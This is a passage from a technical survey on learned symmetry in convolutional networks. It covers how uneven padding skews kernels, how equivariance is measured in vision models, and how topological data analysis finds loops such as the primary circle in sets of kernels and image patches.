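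A single network can score high only if the average kernel over runs is nonzero and the network's own mean kernel is close to that average. Wide layers help with the second condition. The channels inside a network are interchangeable before training, so every kernel in an inner layer has the same average over runs. If the kernels in one network also vary almost independently, their mean is closer to that average in a wider layer, as in the earlier example with a tiny offset.

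This would explain an observation by Alsallakh and colleagues, reported without figures, that drastically reducing a model's capacity seems to reduce its symmetry. They suggest that symmetry may help regularise networks with more weights than they need, but averaging over fewer kernels would produce the same loss of symmetry even if symmetry had no benefit. A fair comparison would average the same number of kernels from the large and the small network.

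Even a wide network may lack symmetry, however, because the kernels of a trained network are not independent. They could all lean left in one run and right in the next. The average over runs would be symmetric even though each network was not.

The condition on the data is a more serious restriction. Ordinary photographs nearly meet it for only one of the seven transformations, the left-right reflection. Apart from lettering, a mirrored street looks as natural as the original, but an upside-down street does not. A half turn leaves the label unchanged, but that isn't enough, because step 2 requires upside-down photographs to be as common as upright ones. Random horizontal flipping, the usual augmentation for photographs, makes the condition hold exactly for the left-right reflection.

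For VGG-16 with flipped 224-pixel photographs, the argument implies that the left and right columns of the mean kernel should match when averaged over runs. It implies nothing about the top and bottom rows. The horizontal edge detector $E_{90}$ has matching left and right columns, yet it scores lower than random weights.

Alsallakh and colleagues noticed that random horizontal flipping improves the symmetry, which fits the argument, but they give no figures for this either. If the argument is right, flipping should mainly reduce the distance between the mean kernel and its left-right mirror image. This would not be visible in a score averaged over all seven transformations. Listing the seven distances separately, with and without flipping, would test the prediction.

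Any symmetry that photographs produce under quarter turns and up-down reflections must have another source. It may come from the offset, or small patches may be more symmetric than whole scenes. Nine pixels of fur or foliage look much the same upside down, even though the animal or the tree does not.

### How uneven padding breaks the symmetry

Step 1 of the argument requires a layer to treat all sides of the image alike, and some common layers do not. In ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, Alsallakh and colleagues found mostly symmetric mean kernels but sharp drops in the score at two layers, layer2.01 and layer3.01. Both have a stride of 2, so the kernel moves two pixels at a time and halves the width and height of the feature map. Other architectures also have drops at or near the layers that shrink the map. The data cannot explain the drops, because other ImageNet classifiers trained with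 the same augmentation and method do not have them.

Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2021) had already identified the cause in *Mind the Pad*. Most convolutional layers surround their input with a border of zeros, called padding, so that the kernel can be centred on the outermost pixels. With a stride of 2, the kernel may never reach the padding on one side.

Suppose a 3×3 kernel moves with stride 2 along a row of 224 pixels, numbered 1 to 224, with padding zeros at positions 0 and 225. It covers positions 0–2, then 2–4, and so on up to 222–224. Another step would need position 226, which is past the end of the padded row, so the kernel never reaches the zero on the right. In a row of 225 pixels, that zero is at position 226, and the last step covers 224–226, which includes it. The same happens from top to bottom, so a 224×224 image has effective padding only at the left and top, while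 a 225×225 image has it on all sides.

In general, a layer with stride $s$, kernel width $k$ and $p$ zeros on each side uses its padding evenly if the input width $w_{\text{in}}$ and the output width $w_{\text{out}}$ satisfy

$$w_{\text{in}}=s\,(w_{\text{out}}-1)+k-2p$$

For $s=2$, $k=3$ and $p=1$ the right-hand side is $2w_{\text{out}}-1$, so the input width must be odd. A ResNet shrinks its input five times. Starting from 224 pixels, the widths before each reduction are 224, 112, 56, 28 and 14, all of them even. Starting from 225, they are 225, 113, 57, 29 and 15, all odd. Any input size of the form $32a+1$, such as 193, 225 or 257, gives an odd width before every reduction.

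With 224-pixel inputs, the left column and top row of the kernels in the affected layers sometimes fall on padding zeros, but the right column and bottom row never do. The left column falls on zeros at one in 28 horizontal positions in layer2.01 and at one in 14 in layer3.01. Training adapts the weights to this imbalance.

The kernel's positions explain the link to step 1. On 224 pixels, its centre visits pixels 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 223. Mirroring moves these to pixels 224, 222, 220 and so on down to 2, all of which the kernel skips. Reflecting both the image and the kernels therefore changes the values in the feature map as well as their positions. On 225 pixels, the centre visits every odd pixel from 1 to 225, and mirroring leaves this set unchanged.

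### Evidence for the cause

In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh and colleagues retrained four ResNets and a MobileNet on 225-pixel images, made by adding one row and one column of constant value on randomly chosen sides, so the images contained no new information. The mean kernels they show, from three of the ResNets, became far more symmetric. VGG-16, by contrast, shrinks its feature maps by taking the maximum over 2×2 blocks, with no padding and no weights. An input size of 224 suits it because 224 divides evenly by 32. With 225 pixels some rows and columns go unused, yet most of its mean kernels stay highly symmetric. So an unsuitable input size does little harm to symmetry unless learned kernels are applied to zero padding on only one side.

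Circular padding, which fills the border with values from the opposite side of the feature map, also gave ResNet-18 highly symmetric mean kernels, even though the images were still 224 pixels wide. This again suggests that the zeros used in padding cause the asymmetry.

The effect on accuracy is less certain. All five networks did better with 225-pixel images than with 224-pixel ones, by between 0.30 and 0.61 percentage points. ResNet-18 rose from 69.93% to 70.27%. To rule out the larger image as the reason, Alsallakh and colleagues retrained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on 226-pixel images and saw no further gain. But for ResNet-50 with zero padding and 224-pixel images, the paper gives an accuracy of 75.65% in one place and 76.15% in another. This 0.50-point gap is larger than the 0.36 points that ResNet-50 gained from the extra pixel. The improvement in all five networks is some evidence of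 a real effect, but measuring its size would require repeated runs.

Padding can do more damage in tasks that depend on exact positions. The investigation began when a traffic-light detector detected a light in one video frame but missed it in the next, after the scene shifted slightly. Padding had created bands in the feature maps where the detector favoured "background", and a clearly visible light inside such a band received a detection score of 7%. Retraining with mirrored pixels instead of zeros raised the average precision from 49.6% to 57% at the standard overlap threshold. This experiment changed all the padding in the network, so it does not show how much harm lopsided kernels do on their own.

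### Four remedies

Alsallakh and colleagues later compared four remedies on ResNet-50 and charted the symmetry profile for each:

| Remedy | What it changes |
|---|---|
| 225-pixel images | The kernels meet zeros on all four sides |
| Partial convolution | The layer treats positions outside the map as missing and rescales its sums |
| Spatially balanced pooling | The unused part of the input no longer lies always on the same side |
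| Anti-aliasing | A blur smooths the feature map before the network discards positions |

They report that each can restore much of the lost symmetry, and conclude that the lopsidedness carries no information about the task, since it disappears once the padding is even. A drop in a symmetry profile at a layer with stride 2 is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything directional about its images.

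The third remedy is balanced pooling, from *Mind the Pool* by Alsallakh, Yan and colleagues. They found that networks adapt to the size of their training images. Accuracy falls markedly at some other sizes and recovers at favourable ones, because the layers that shrink the feature maps leave part of the input unused at some sizes, which skews the weights. According to the slides for the same work, balanced pooling randomly varies which part is unused, so the network cannot come to rely on the same part being left out. The paper reports that this improves both robustness to shifts and accuracy across input sizes.

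The symmetry in anti-aliased networks is surprising because they trained on 224-pixel images with ordinary zero padding. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh and colleagues suggest that the blur softens the sharp edge between the image and the zeros, and they call for further analysis. A simpler reason may be that the learned convolution in the anti-aliased design moves one pixel at a time, and a fixed blur then shrinks the output. The learned kernels therefore overlap the zeros equally often on every side, and the uneven step has no trainable weights.

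Uneven padding might also explain the off-centre squares that Babaiee and colleagues found in 5×5 kernels and attributed to the small size of the grid. With two zeros on each side and a stride of 2, a 5×5 kernel also uses its padding evenly only if the input width is odd. If the squares occur in such layers, retraining with an odd input width should centre them.

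## Does symmetry in the weights make the network respond symmetrically?

More even padding makes mean kernels more symmetric, and Alsallakh and colleagues tested whether it also makes a network's output more consistent. They started with a segmentation model with a ResNet-50 backbone, which pads with zeros and has the usual drops in its symmetry profile. When they retrained it with partial convolution, one of the four remedies above, the lopsided mean kernels disappeared.

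| | Zero padding | Partial convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (mean IoU) | 60.5% | 60.7% |
| Flip consistency | 91.42% | 93.61% |
| Shift consistency | 95.42% | 98.06% |

Mean IoU is the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by the area of their union, averaged over classes. Flip consistency is the share of pixels that get the same label whether the image is mirrored before segmentation or the label map is mirrored afterwards. Shift consistency is the same measure for shifts, excluding the strip that the shift leaves empty. Accuracy hardly changed, but the share of inconsistent pixels fell by about a quarter for flips and by more than half for shifts.

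The padding changed too, so this does not show that symmetric kernels caused the improvement. A shift moves objects relative to the border, where the padded zeros affect any kernel's output. Away from the border, shifting the input by whole pixels shifts a convolution's output by the same amount, whether or not the kernel is symmetric, so kernel symmetry is an unlikely cause of the larger of the two gains. Flip consistency depends on the kernels, but the mean kernel does not determine it. Each column also describes a single trained network.

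Running both sets of trained weights with both kinds of padding would help separate the effect of the weights from that of the padding. If the gain in flip consistency came from the weights, it should largely remain after switching back to zero padding. Each network would probably lose some accuracy with the other's padding, since it has adapted to its own.

Alsallakh and colleagues also observe that VGG classifiers are more consistent under shifts than standard ResNets of similar accuracy, and that anti-aliased ResNets close the gap. They take this as further support for the role of symmetry. But the blur in an anti-aliased network improves shift consistency directly, so it could produce both the symmetric kernels and the consistent output without one causing the other.

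### What a single kernel preserves

For a single kernel the link between weights and responses is exact. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, demonstrate it on all 65,536 possible 4×4 images with two brightness values. They filtered every image and its rotated copies, simplified the outputs to a few totals, and computed the normalised mutual information between the output $Y$ for the original and the output $Y'$ for the copy:

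$$\mathrm{NMI}(Y,Y')=\frac{2\,I(Y;Y')}{H(Y)+H(Y')}$$

The entropy $H$ measures how uncertain an output is, and $I$ measures how much knowing one output reduces the uncertainty about the other. The result is 1 if each output determines the other and 0 if they are independent. The Laplacian, a symmetric spot detector, scored 1 for all three rotations. The Sobel filter is a version of the edge detector $E_0$ with a heavier middle row. It scored 1 for the half turn, which only reverses the sign of its output, but 0.195 for quarter turns.

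Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, gives the general condition that a transformation of the input has a counterpart in the features exactly when any two inputs that produce identical features still do so after both are transformed. $E_0$ violates this condition for quarter turns because it gives the same output for a uniform patch and a horizontal boundary, but different outputs after both are rotated. Other kernels in the layer may distinguish the two unrotated inputs, so a measurement has to cover whole layers.

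### Fitting the transformation

The classic measurement comes from Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They estimate the transformation $T'_g$ of the features from data. If $\phi(x)$ denotes a layer's features for the image $x$, they look for a matrix $A_g$ and a vector $b_g$ such that $\phi(T_gx)\approx A_g\phi(x)+b_g$, by minimising

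$$\lambda R(A_g)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(\phi(T_gx_i),\,A_g\phi(x_i)+b_g\big)$$

The loss $\ell$ measures the prediction error, and the penalty $R$ forces each predicted feature to depend on only a few others. For convolutional networks, they move the positions in each feature map and then mix the channels with a small bank of filters. They can also train this bank to restore the network's classifications instead of its features. To do this, they transform the image, insert the bank after one layer to undo the effect, and leave the later layers unchanged.

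The table gives their results for AlexNet, a classifier from 2012 with five convolutional layers. Each cell lists the classification error on ImageNet and, in brackets, the share of channels that need no mixing with others because their maps flip or turn with the image. The error on unmodified images is 43%.

| Correction after | Left-right flip | Up-down flip | Quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| no layer | 44% | 75% | 75% |
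| layer 1 | 43% (54%) | 43% (55%) | 44% (44%) |
| layer 2 | 45% (51%) | 46% (18%) | 46% (11%) |
| layer 3 | 45% (62%) | 46% (34%) | 47% (31%) |
| layer 4 | 44% (89%) | 48% (32%) | 49% (26%) |
| layer 5 | 44% (100%) | 51% (18%) | 53% (22%) |

AlexNet needs no correction for left-right flips, and by the fifth layer this is true of nearly all its individual channels. Rotating the image by 90 degrees nearly doubles the error. A linear correction removes almost all of this added error when applied after the first layer, but only about two thirds when applied after the fifth. The difference between left-right and up-down flips is consistent with the previous section's argument that ordinary photographs are statistically symmetric only from left to right.

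A successful correction does not prove that the features transform as expected, because the filter bank may learn to help the classifier without reproducing the features. Lenc and Vedaldi found that, from the third layer on, the bank trained on classification gave much better classifications but reconstructed the features less well. A geometric score can also be misleading, since Sun found in experiments with changes of hue that a random map could score higher than a correctly fitted one while destroying the network's later computations.

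### Small shifts and rotations

Gruver and colleagues assume that $T'_g$ is known and measure how quickly the function departs from equivariance as a transformation begins. They rotate the image by a tiny angle $t$, rotate the output back if it is image-like, and compare it with the original output:

$$\mathcal L f(x)=\lim_{t\to0}\frac1t\Big(T_t'^{-1}f(T_tx)-f(x)\Big),\qquad \mathrm{LEE}(f)=\frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb E_x\lVert\mathcal L f(x)\rVert^2$$

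$\mathcal Lf$ is the Lie derivative, $d$ is the number of outputs, and LEE stands for local equivariance error. $T'_t$ leaves class scores unchanged, so for them the formula measures invariance.

In a test of 410 ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, more accurate models responded more consistently to shifts, rotations and shears. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and relate them through attention. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks were no more consistent than the others, even under shifts. Larger models, more data and better training methods reduced inconsistency under shifts more than anti-aliasing did in a ResNet-50.

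Gruver and colleagues attribute much of the remaining error to aliasing. A row of eight pixels cannot represent a wave with seven cycles. The wave's samples match those of a wave with one cycle, and if the scene moves slightly to the right, this false wave moves seven times as far to the left. Tests with whole-pixel shifts miss the problem, because moving a one-cycle wave seven pixels to the left has the same effect as moving it one pixel to the right. ReLUs create high frequencies by putting sharp corners into smooth signals, and downsampling leaves fewer pixels to represent them. Symmetric kernels don't prevent either of these effects. In ResNet-50, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for shifts, rotations and scaling, which also suggests a common cause.

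These results provide little evidence about D4. No series of small rotations and shifts can produce a reflection, and a classifier that tolerates a slight tilt may still fail after a quarter turn. The errors were also larger on test images than on training images, and larger still on medical images. But training can help a lot if the data contain large rotations. A vision transformer fine-tuned on digits at all angles had an error rate of 1.14%, compared with 2.28% for Cohen and Welling's rotation-equivariant network and 0.68% for the best equivariant network in the comparison.

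### Matching feature maps across channels

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, look for exchanges between channels, as in the example of the four edge detectors. For each channel $c$ they compute two scores:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{same channel:}\quad & r\big(f(T_gx)_c,\;T_gf(x)_c\big)\\ \text{best channel:}\quad & \max_{c'}\,r\big(f(T_gx)_c,\;T_gf(x)_{c'}\big)\end{aligned}$$

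Here $r$ is the correlation between two feature maps. Earlier studies used cosine similarity, which rises when the average activation is large, even if the patterns don't match. The paper calls the same-channel score "invariance" and prints its formula without the second $T_g$. With that formula, the rotationally symmetric filters in the paper's own check would not reach their reported perfect score.

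The study tested four convolutional networks, a vision transformer and MLP-Mixer (a related design without attention) on 2,000 ImageNet images. The two scores were identical for shifts, but for rotations by multiples of 90 degrees the best-channel score was clearly higher in the early layers. A small convolutional network trained on digits gave the same result. Bruintjes and colleagues conclude that networks learn rotated copies of a feature in different channels more than they learn symmetric features. This favours claim (c) over claim (a).

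This evidence is weaker than it looks, however. The best-channel score can never be lower than the same-channel score, and the best of several hundred unrelated maps will match fairly well by chance. Computing the score on an untrained network would show how well. The score is also computed by matching each channel separately for each rotation, so it does not test whether the matches form one consistent rearrangement, as (d) requires.

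Before the final pooling step, which averages each feature map over all positions, the convolutional networks were generally more equivariant than the other two models under both shifts and rotations. For rotations, the vision transformer and two EfficientNets scored low in the earlier layers but highest at the output, while ResNeXt-101 and Inception-V3 went from highest to lowest. A network's output can therefore be relatively stable under rotation even if its inner layers are not very equivariant. Higher equivariance in the early and middle layers was associated with higher ImageNet accuracy for shifts but not for rotations, though these correlations are uncertain with only six models.

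The experiment with digits also tested whether training on rotated data makes inner layers more equivariant. One network trained on upright digits, another trained on digits turned by random multiples of 90 degrees, and a third learned to identify both the digit and its rotation. Their scores differed only in the last layers.

### Where invariance arises

Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, reached a similar result with a measure they call G-empirical equivariance deviation, or G-EED. For a group $G$ of transformations and a set $D$ of images,

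$$E(f,G)=\frac{1}{|D|\,|G|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{g\in G} m\big(f(T_gx),\;T'_g\hat f(x)\big)$$

where $m$ is a measure of distance and $\hat f(x)$ averages the output over all transformations that should leave it unchanged. In a test of invariance these are all the transformations in the group, so $E$ measures how widely the outputs for an image's different orientations scatter around their mean.

Kvinge and colleagues trained 20 convolutional networks on randomly rotated digits, ten ordinary and ten with rotation built in, and tested them with rotations in steps of 45 degrees. All 20 exceeded 98% accuracy. In the ordinary networks, training made the final features and the class probabilities more invariant, but it did not make the feature maps of the inner layers more equivariant. They conclude that the invariance arises in the last layers. Their main test of the inner layers checks only whether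 each channel rotates by itself, so it would give a poor score even to the four edge detectors. This is evidence against growing symmetry within single channels, but it cannot rule out exchanges between them.

A network can show low deviation without having learned symmetry. Under rotation, the class probabilities of untrained networks changed less than those of the trained networks with rotation built in, probably because an untrained network hardly responds to its input. The untrained networks' final features, however, were far less invariant than those of trained networks.

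The training method and the earlier training data also affect how symmetrically a network responds. Of four pretrained ResNets, one trained with SimCLR was clearly the most invariant to left-right reflection. SimCLR rewards similar features for an image and its altered copies, including mirrored ones. In another test, on ships seen from above, networks that started from ImageNet weights ended with less rotation-invariant features than networks that started from random weights, as would be expected if training on upright photographs makes a network distinguish orientations.

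### Do smaller networks respond more symmetrically?

Two findings about network size appear to conflict. Alsallakh and colleagues say that mean kernels become symmetric only in networks with more weights than they need. Bruintjes and colleagues trained versions of WideResNet-40 with one, two, four and eight times the standard number of channels on CIFAR-10, and found that the narrower ones had more equivariant inner layers. They suggest that a small network has to represent its input efficiently, which favours equivariant features. Choosing the best of many channels would favour the wide networks, so it cannot explain this result.

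Both findings can hold because they concern different properties. The WideResNet-40 experiment measured responses to shifts, and a network can follow shifts without symmetric kernels. The weight study measured mean kernels, which may be less symmetric in a narrow network because there are fewer kernels to average. The same network's feature maps could still follow shifts more closely.

Gruver and colleagues found that larger models are more equivariant, but this does not contradict the pattern here either, because they measured final outputs under very small shifts. In WideResNet-40, width made no difference to the final layer's invariance. Measuring kernel symmetry, responses to shifts and responses to quarter turns in one series of networks of different widths would show how they are related.

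### Measurements on newer vision models

Much of this evidence comes from networks that are no longer current, and recent work has also revised the methods. For real networks, Schlesinger and colleagues use centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which does not require them to know or fit $T'_g$. (The "kernel" in its name is a table of similarities between inputs, not a grid of weights.) They compute the similarity between every pair of images from a layer's features, then do the same for the rotated images. If $A$ and $B$ are the two tables after centring,

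$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle A,B\rangle}{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert B\rVert}$$

The score is 1 if rotating the images leaves the pattern of similarities unchanged apart from its overall scale, which includes cases where the rotation exchanges channels. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) proposed another measure that does not assume a particular $T'_g$, but Schlesinger and colleagues found that this measure misses rotations that also mix channels.

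Researchers trained convolutional networks, vision transformers and other models on tasks including image recognition, recolouring and simulated fluid flow, with ten runs per combination. Training on rotated data raised the final layer's score on most tasks, but not on recolouring. The difference in score between models trained with and without rotation is more informative than the score itself, because a layer can score well simply by preserving the image. Raw pixels score exactly 1 for quarter turns, since the turn only rearranges them.

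Schlesinger and colleagues also criticise the local equivariance error. In a test on sets of points, a version of it ranked a network with exact rotation equivariance last and an untrained network first. The equivariant network scored badly because the error was calculated with the wrong transformation for the features, and the untrained network scored well because its output hardly changed with its input. The wrong transformation is not a problem in Gruver and colleagues' comparison of classifiers, because class scores should stay the same when the input is transformed.

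Large pretrained image encoders are not invariant to rotation either. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compares features before and after rotation in models including CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and Qwen2.5-VL. The similarity falls as the angle grows, most steeply in DINOv2. The features could still be equivariant, meaning that they change predictably as the image rotates, but this comparison does not test that.

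Training also does not reliably improve equivariance under quarter turns. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) measures the equivariance error of VMamba-T, a recent vision model without built-in rotation symmetry, before and after training. The error rose from 0.17 to 0.44 in one setting and fell from 0.35 to 0.20 in another.

The most direct test is to change the weights and observe the response. In *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees*, Rahman, Lim and colleagues (2026) project the weights of pretrained networks towards weights that make the layers equivariant, with adjustable strength. They prove limits on the remaining equivariance error, and on ImageNet they report lower equivariance error and better performance. Symmetry in the weights can therefore make a network respond more symmetrically. However, the symmetry they impose makes whole layers equivariant, which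 a symmetric mean kernel does not.

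## How does topological analysis find a shape in a set of kernels?

Claim (c), that a layer contains the rotated and reflected copies of its kernels, is about the whole set of kernels. Symmetry scores describe a single kernel or an average of many, and equivariance measurements describe responses. Topological data analysis is a way to study the whole set without deciding in advance which copies to look for. It treats each kernel as a point in space and measures the shape of the cloud these points form. For example, if a layer has edge detectors at every angle, the cloud contains a closed loop.

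### From kernels to points

The nine weights of a 3×3 kernel are the coordinates of a point in nine-dimensional space. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson subtract each kernel's average weight and then divide the kernel by its length. The subtraction makes the weights add up to zero, which leaves eight free dimensions. The division puts every point at distance 1 from the origin. The points therefore lie on a sphere whose surface has seven dimensions, just as the surface of an ordinary ball has two.

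The edge with an offset that scored 0.84 earlier maps to exactly the same point as $E_0$, so the mean kernel's problem with offsets does not arise here.

The distances between edge detectors are the same as in the symmetry score, $\sqrt2$ for a quarter turn and 2 for a half turn. Mixtures of $E_0$ and $E_{90}$ supply the orientations in between:

$$K_\theta=\frac{\cos\theta\,E_0+\sin\theta\,E_{90}}{\sqrt6},\qquad K_{45^\circ}=\frac1{\sqrt{12}}\begin{pmatrix}-2&-1&0\\-1&0&1\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

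The kernel at 45 degrees is a diagonal edge, dark at the top left and bright at the bottom right. As $\theta$ runs through 360 degrees, $K_\theta$ traces a circle of radius 1, which is the ideal form of the primary circle.

A kernel with nine equal weights cannot be placed on the sphere, because subtracting the mean leaves only zeros. An almost flat kernel can be placed, but its position depends entirely on slight differences between its weights, which the division magnifies to the same overall size as those in any other kernel. Some points in the cloud are therefore little more than noise.

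Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson often pool the kernels of many trained networks to get enough points. The pool can have a symmetry that no single network has, as the argument from random starting weights showed.

### Keeping the crowded regions

The next step, density filtration, removes the scattered points. For each point, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson measure the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, which is short in crowded regions. They keep only the fraction p of points with the shortest distances. In one case, they started with 6,400 first-layer kernels from 100 small networks and kept 1,920, using k = 200 and p = 0.3.

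Both k and p affect the shape. Ghrist's *Barcodes* explains that a larger k averages over more neighbours and blurs finer variations in density. A small p can break a loop. For example, if most edge detectors are close to vertical or horizontal, a small p removes the diagonal ones and leaves four separate clumps. A shape that appears over a range of settings is therefore better evidence than one that appears at a single setting.

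### Joining the points

Separate points have no loops, so topological analysis first connects the points that are close together. It draws an edge between any two points that are at most a chosen distance $r$ apart, then fills in a triangle wherever three points are all within $r$ of one another, a solid tetrahedron wherever four are, and so on. The result is the Vietoris–Rips complex, which Adams defines in *An Introduction to Applied and Computational Topology* as the collection of all finite sets of points whose diameter is at most $r$.

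Betti numbers describe the shape of this complex. $\beta_0$ counts its connected pieces, $\beta_1$ its independent loops and $\beta_2$ the voids it encloses. In *Topology and Data*, Carlsson (2009) illustrates $\beta_1$ with the letter A, for which it is 1, and the letter B, for which it is 2. Bending or stretching a letter does not change its $\beta_1$.

Calculating Betti numbers takes only linear algebra. A matrix $\partial_1$ lists the two ends of every edge, and a matrix $\partial_2$ lists the three edges of every triangle. Then

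$$\beta_1=(\text{number of edges}-\operatorname{rank}\partial_1)-\operatorname{rank}\partial_2$$

The bracket counts the independent closed paths, and the last term subtracts those that triangles fill in.

The four edge detectors, for example, are separate points when $r$ is below $\sqrt2$. At $r=\sqrt2$, edges join each detector to its two quarter-turned neighbours. The matrix $\partial_1$ has rank 3, and there are no triangles because any three detectors include an opposite pair at distance 2, so $\beta_1=4-3-0=1$. At $r=2$, the complex gains the last two edges and all four triangles, $\partial_2$ has rank 3, and $\beta_1=6-3-3=0$.

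### Barcodes and lifetimes

A small $r$ leaves the points disconnected and a large $r$ fills every hole, and Ghrist considers it a mistake to search for the best value in between. Persistent homology uses all values instead. The complex only grows as $r$ increases, so one can follow each loop from the scale where it appears to the scale where triangles fill it in. A barcode shows each loop as a horizontal bar between these two scales. The bar's length is the loop's lifetime, and the number of bars that cover a given $r$ is $\beta_1$ at that scale. Pieces and voids have their own barcodes. Researchers usually read long bars as real structure and short ones as noise.

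The table gives the bar of the main loop for evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, such as the primary circle.

| Points on the circle | Loop appears at | Loop disappears at |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 0.52 | 1.73 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 1.75 |

The loop appears when $r$ reaches the gap between neighbours, so a late start indicates missing orientations. It disappears near $\sqrt3\approx1.73$, when a triangle first contains the centre. Smaller triangles fill only strips along the rim. The corners of a triangle containing the centre divide the circle into three arcs. The largest arc is at least 120 degrees, so the triangle's longest side is at least $2\sin60^\circ=\sqrt3$. An equilateral triangle has sides of exactly this length, and 12 points include one. With 100 points, the best available triangle is slightly uneven, so its longest side slightly exceeds $\sqrt3$.

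The value $\sqrt3$ is specific to the Vietoris–Rips construction. The Čech complex, which is more faithful but takes more computation, fills a triangle only if balls of radius $r/2$ around its three corners share a point. On the same circle, its loop lasts until $r=2$.

### What a barcode misses

Small errors in the points do little harm. Adams states the stability theorem, which bounds the difference between the barcodes of two clouds $X$ and $Y$:

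$$d_B\big(\mathrm{PH}(X),\mathrm{PH}(Y)\big)\le2\,d_{GH}(X,Y)$$

Here $d_{GH}$ measures how much the two clouds differ in shape, and $d_B$ measures how far the ends of matching bars move. If every point moves by at most 0.05, each end of a long bar moves by at most 0.1. The loop of 12 points would still last at least from 0.62 to 1.63.

The theorem doesn't usefully protect against stray points. An ideal spot detector is $\sqrt2$ away from every point of the primary circle. A single spot added to the cloud connects to the whole circle at $r=1.41$ and fills in the loop, which would otherwise last until $r=1.73$. Many stray kernels scattered across the gap can fill it in at an even smaller $r$, so density filtration comes first.

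A barcode also doesn't record how many kernels lie at each point. In the earlier example with three copies of $E_0$ and one of each of the other three detectors, the loop is the same as it would be with equal numbers, although the mean kernel is asymmetric. Claim (c) can also hold without a loop. A layer of vertical and horizontal line detectors contains all the D4 copies of its members but gives just two points on the sphere.

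The calculation also takes a lot of computing time. A cloud of 1,920 kernels has about 1.2 billion possible triangles, and according to Adams, the time grows with the cube of the number of triangles, edges and other pieces. Researchers therefore use samples of the points or smaller complexes that approximate the full one.

### Mapper

A barcode counts loops but does not show which kernels lie on them. For this, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson use Mapper, which summarises the cloud as a graph in four steps:

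1. Choose a lens, a function that assigns a number to each point. They use two lenses, the cloud's first two principal components, which are the directions in which the points vary most.
2. Cover the range of each lens with overlapping intervals of equal length. Points whose values fall in the same interval (or, with two lenses, the same rectangle) form a bin.
3. Cluster the points of each bin separately. Single-linkage clustering puts two points together if a chain of short steps connects them.
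4. Draw a node for each cluster, and an edge between two nodes if their clusters share at least one point.

In a simple example, the data are 12 evenly spaced points on the unit circle and the lens is the horizontal coordinate. The three bins run from −1.6 to −0.4, from −0.6 to 0.6 and from 0.4 to 1.6. The left and right bins each hold five neighbouring points that form one cluster. The middle bin holds three points at the top of the circle and three at the bottom, and these two groups are too far apart to join, so they form separate clusters. Each middle cluster shares one point with the left cluster and one with the right, so the four nodes form a ring.

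Whether the graph shows a ring depends on the settings. A single bin for the whole range would give one node. If the points were too sparse for the clustering threshold, even a filled disc could split in the middle bin and produce a ring. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson mostly use 30 bins with an overlap of two thirds. They print averages of nearby kernels beside the graph, so a reader can check whether the pattern rotates along a ring.

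Topologists use a version of this construction on continuous spaces. If the overlapping pieces and their intersections have no holes of their own, the pattern of overlaps is guaranteed to have the same Betti numbers as the space. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson noted in 2018 that Mapper did not yet have a similar guarantee that its graph approximated the shape behind the data to any known degree. A graph also contains no filled triangles, so it can't represent a void.

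The choice of lens adds another uncertainty. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson preferred principal components partly because they often gave the best-looking graphs, though they report that their results also hold with other lenses. A ring in a Mapper graph is therefore weaker evidence than a ring with a long bar in the barcode.

### Patches of natural images

Researchers take the shapes they look for in kernels from studies of photographs. The two are comparable because, among patches of equal length, a kernel with zero average weight responds most strongly to the patch with its own pattern. If training fits first-layer kernels to the common patterns in images, the cloud of kernels should resemble the cloud of image patches. The comparison is looser in deeper layers, where the inputs are feature maps rather than images.

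Lee, Pedersen and Mumford (2003), in *The Nonlinear Statistics of High-Contrast Patches in Natural Images*, took 5,000 random 3×3 patches from each of 4,167 photographs. They kept the 1,000 patches with the highest contrast in each, about 4.2 million in total. They used the logarithm of brightness, subtracted each patch's average and divided by its contrast:

$$\lVert x\rVert_D=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i\sim j}(x_i-x_j)^2}$$

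The sum covers all pairs of pixels that share a side. After a change of coordinates, the patches lie on a seven-dimensional sphere, like the kernels. But selecting patches by contrast removes nearly flat ones before the division can magnify their noise, and the procedure for kernels has no such step.

The patches fill this sphere unevenly. Lee and colleagues calculated what a camera records when a straight edge crosses a patch at a given angle and distance from the centre, with each pixel averaging the light that falls on it. These ideal edges form a two-dimensional surface within the sphere. Half of the patches lie within 26 degrees of this surface, in a region that occupies only 9% of the sphere's volume. The density of patches rises towards the surface, roughly as the angular distance from it to the power −2.5.

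The pattern depends on what the sensor records. In images from a laser range finder, which measures distance instead of brightness, high-contrast patches cluster near patterns with only two values. A network trained on such data might therefore need different kernels.

### Three circles

Carlsson, Ishkhanov and colleagues applied density filtration and persistent homology to these high-contrast patches in *On the Local Behavior of Spaces of Natural Images* (2008). The shape they found depends on the number of neighbours k, according to a page from the study that Adams reproduces. The same k covers a smaller share of a larger cloud, so the table converts each k to its equivalent in a cloud of 50,000 patches.

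| k | Shape of the densest patches | Independent loops |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | primary circle | 1 |
| 15 | primary circle and two secondary circles | 5 |
| 1.25 (100 among 4 million) | a surface with small gaps | 2 after filling the gaps |

With a large k, only the primary circle of straight edges remains. With a smaller k, two secondary circles also appear. One consists of patterns that vary only from left to right. It runs from a vertical edge through a vertical line to the opposite edge, and back through a line of the opposite brightness. The other circle contains the same patterns rotated by 90 degrees.

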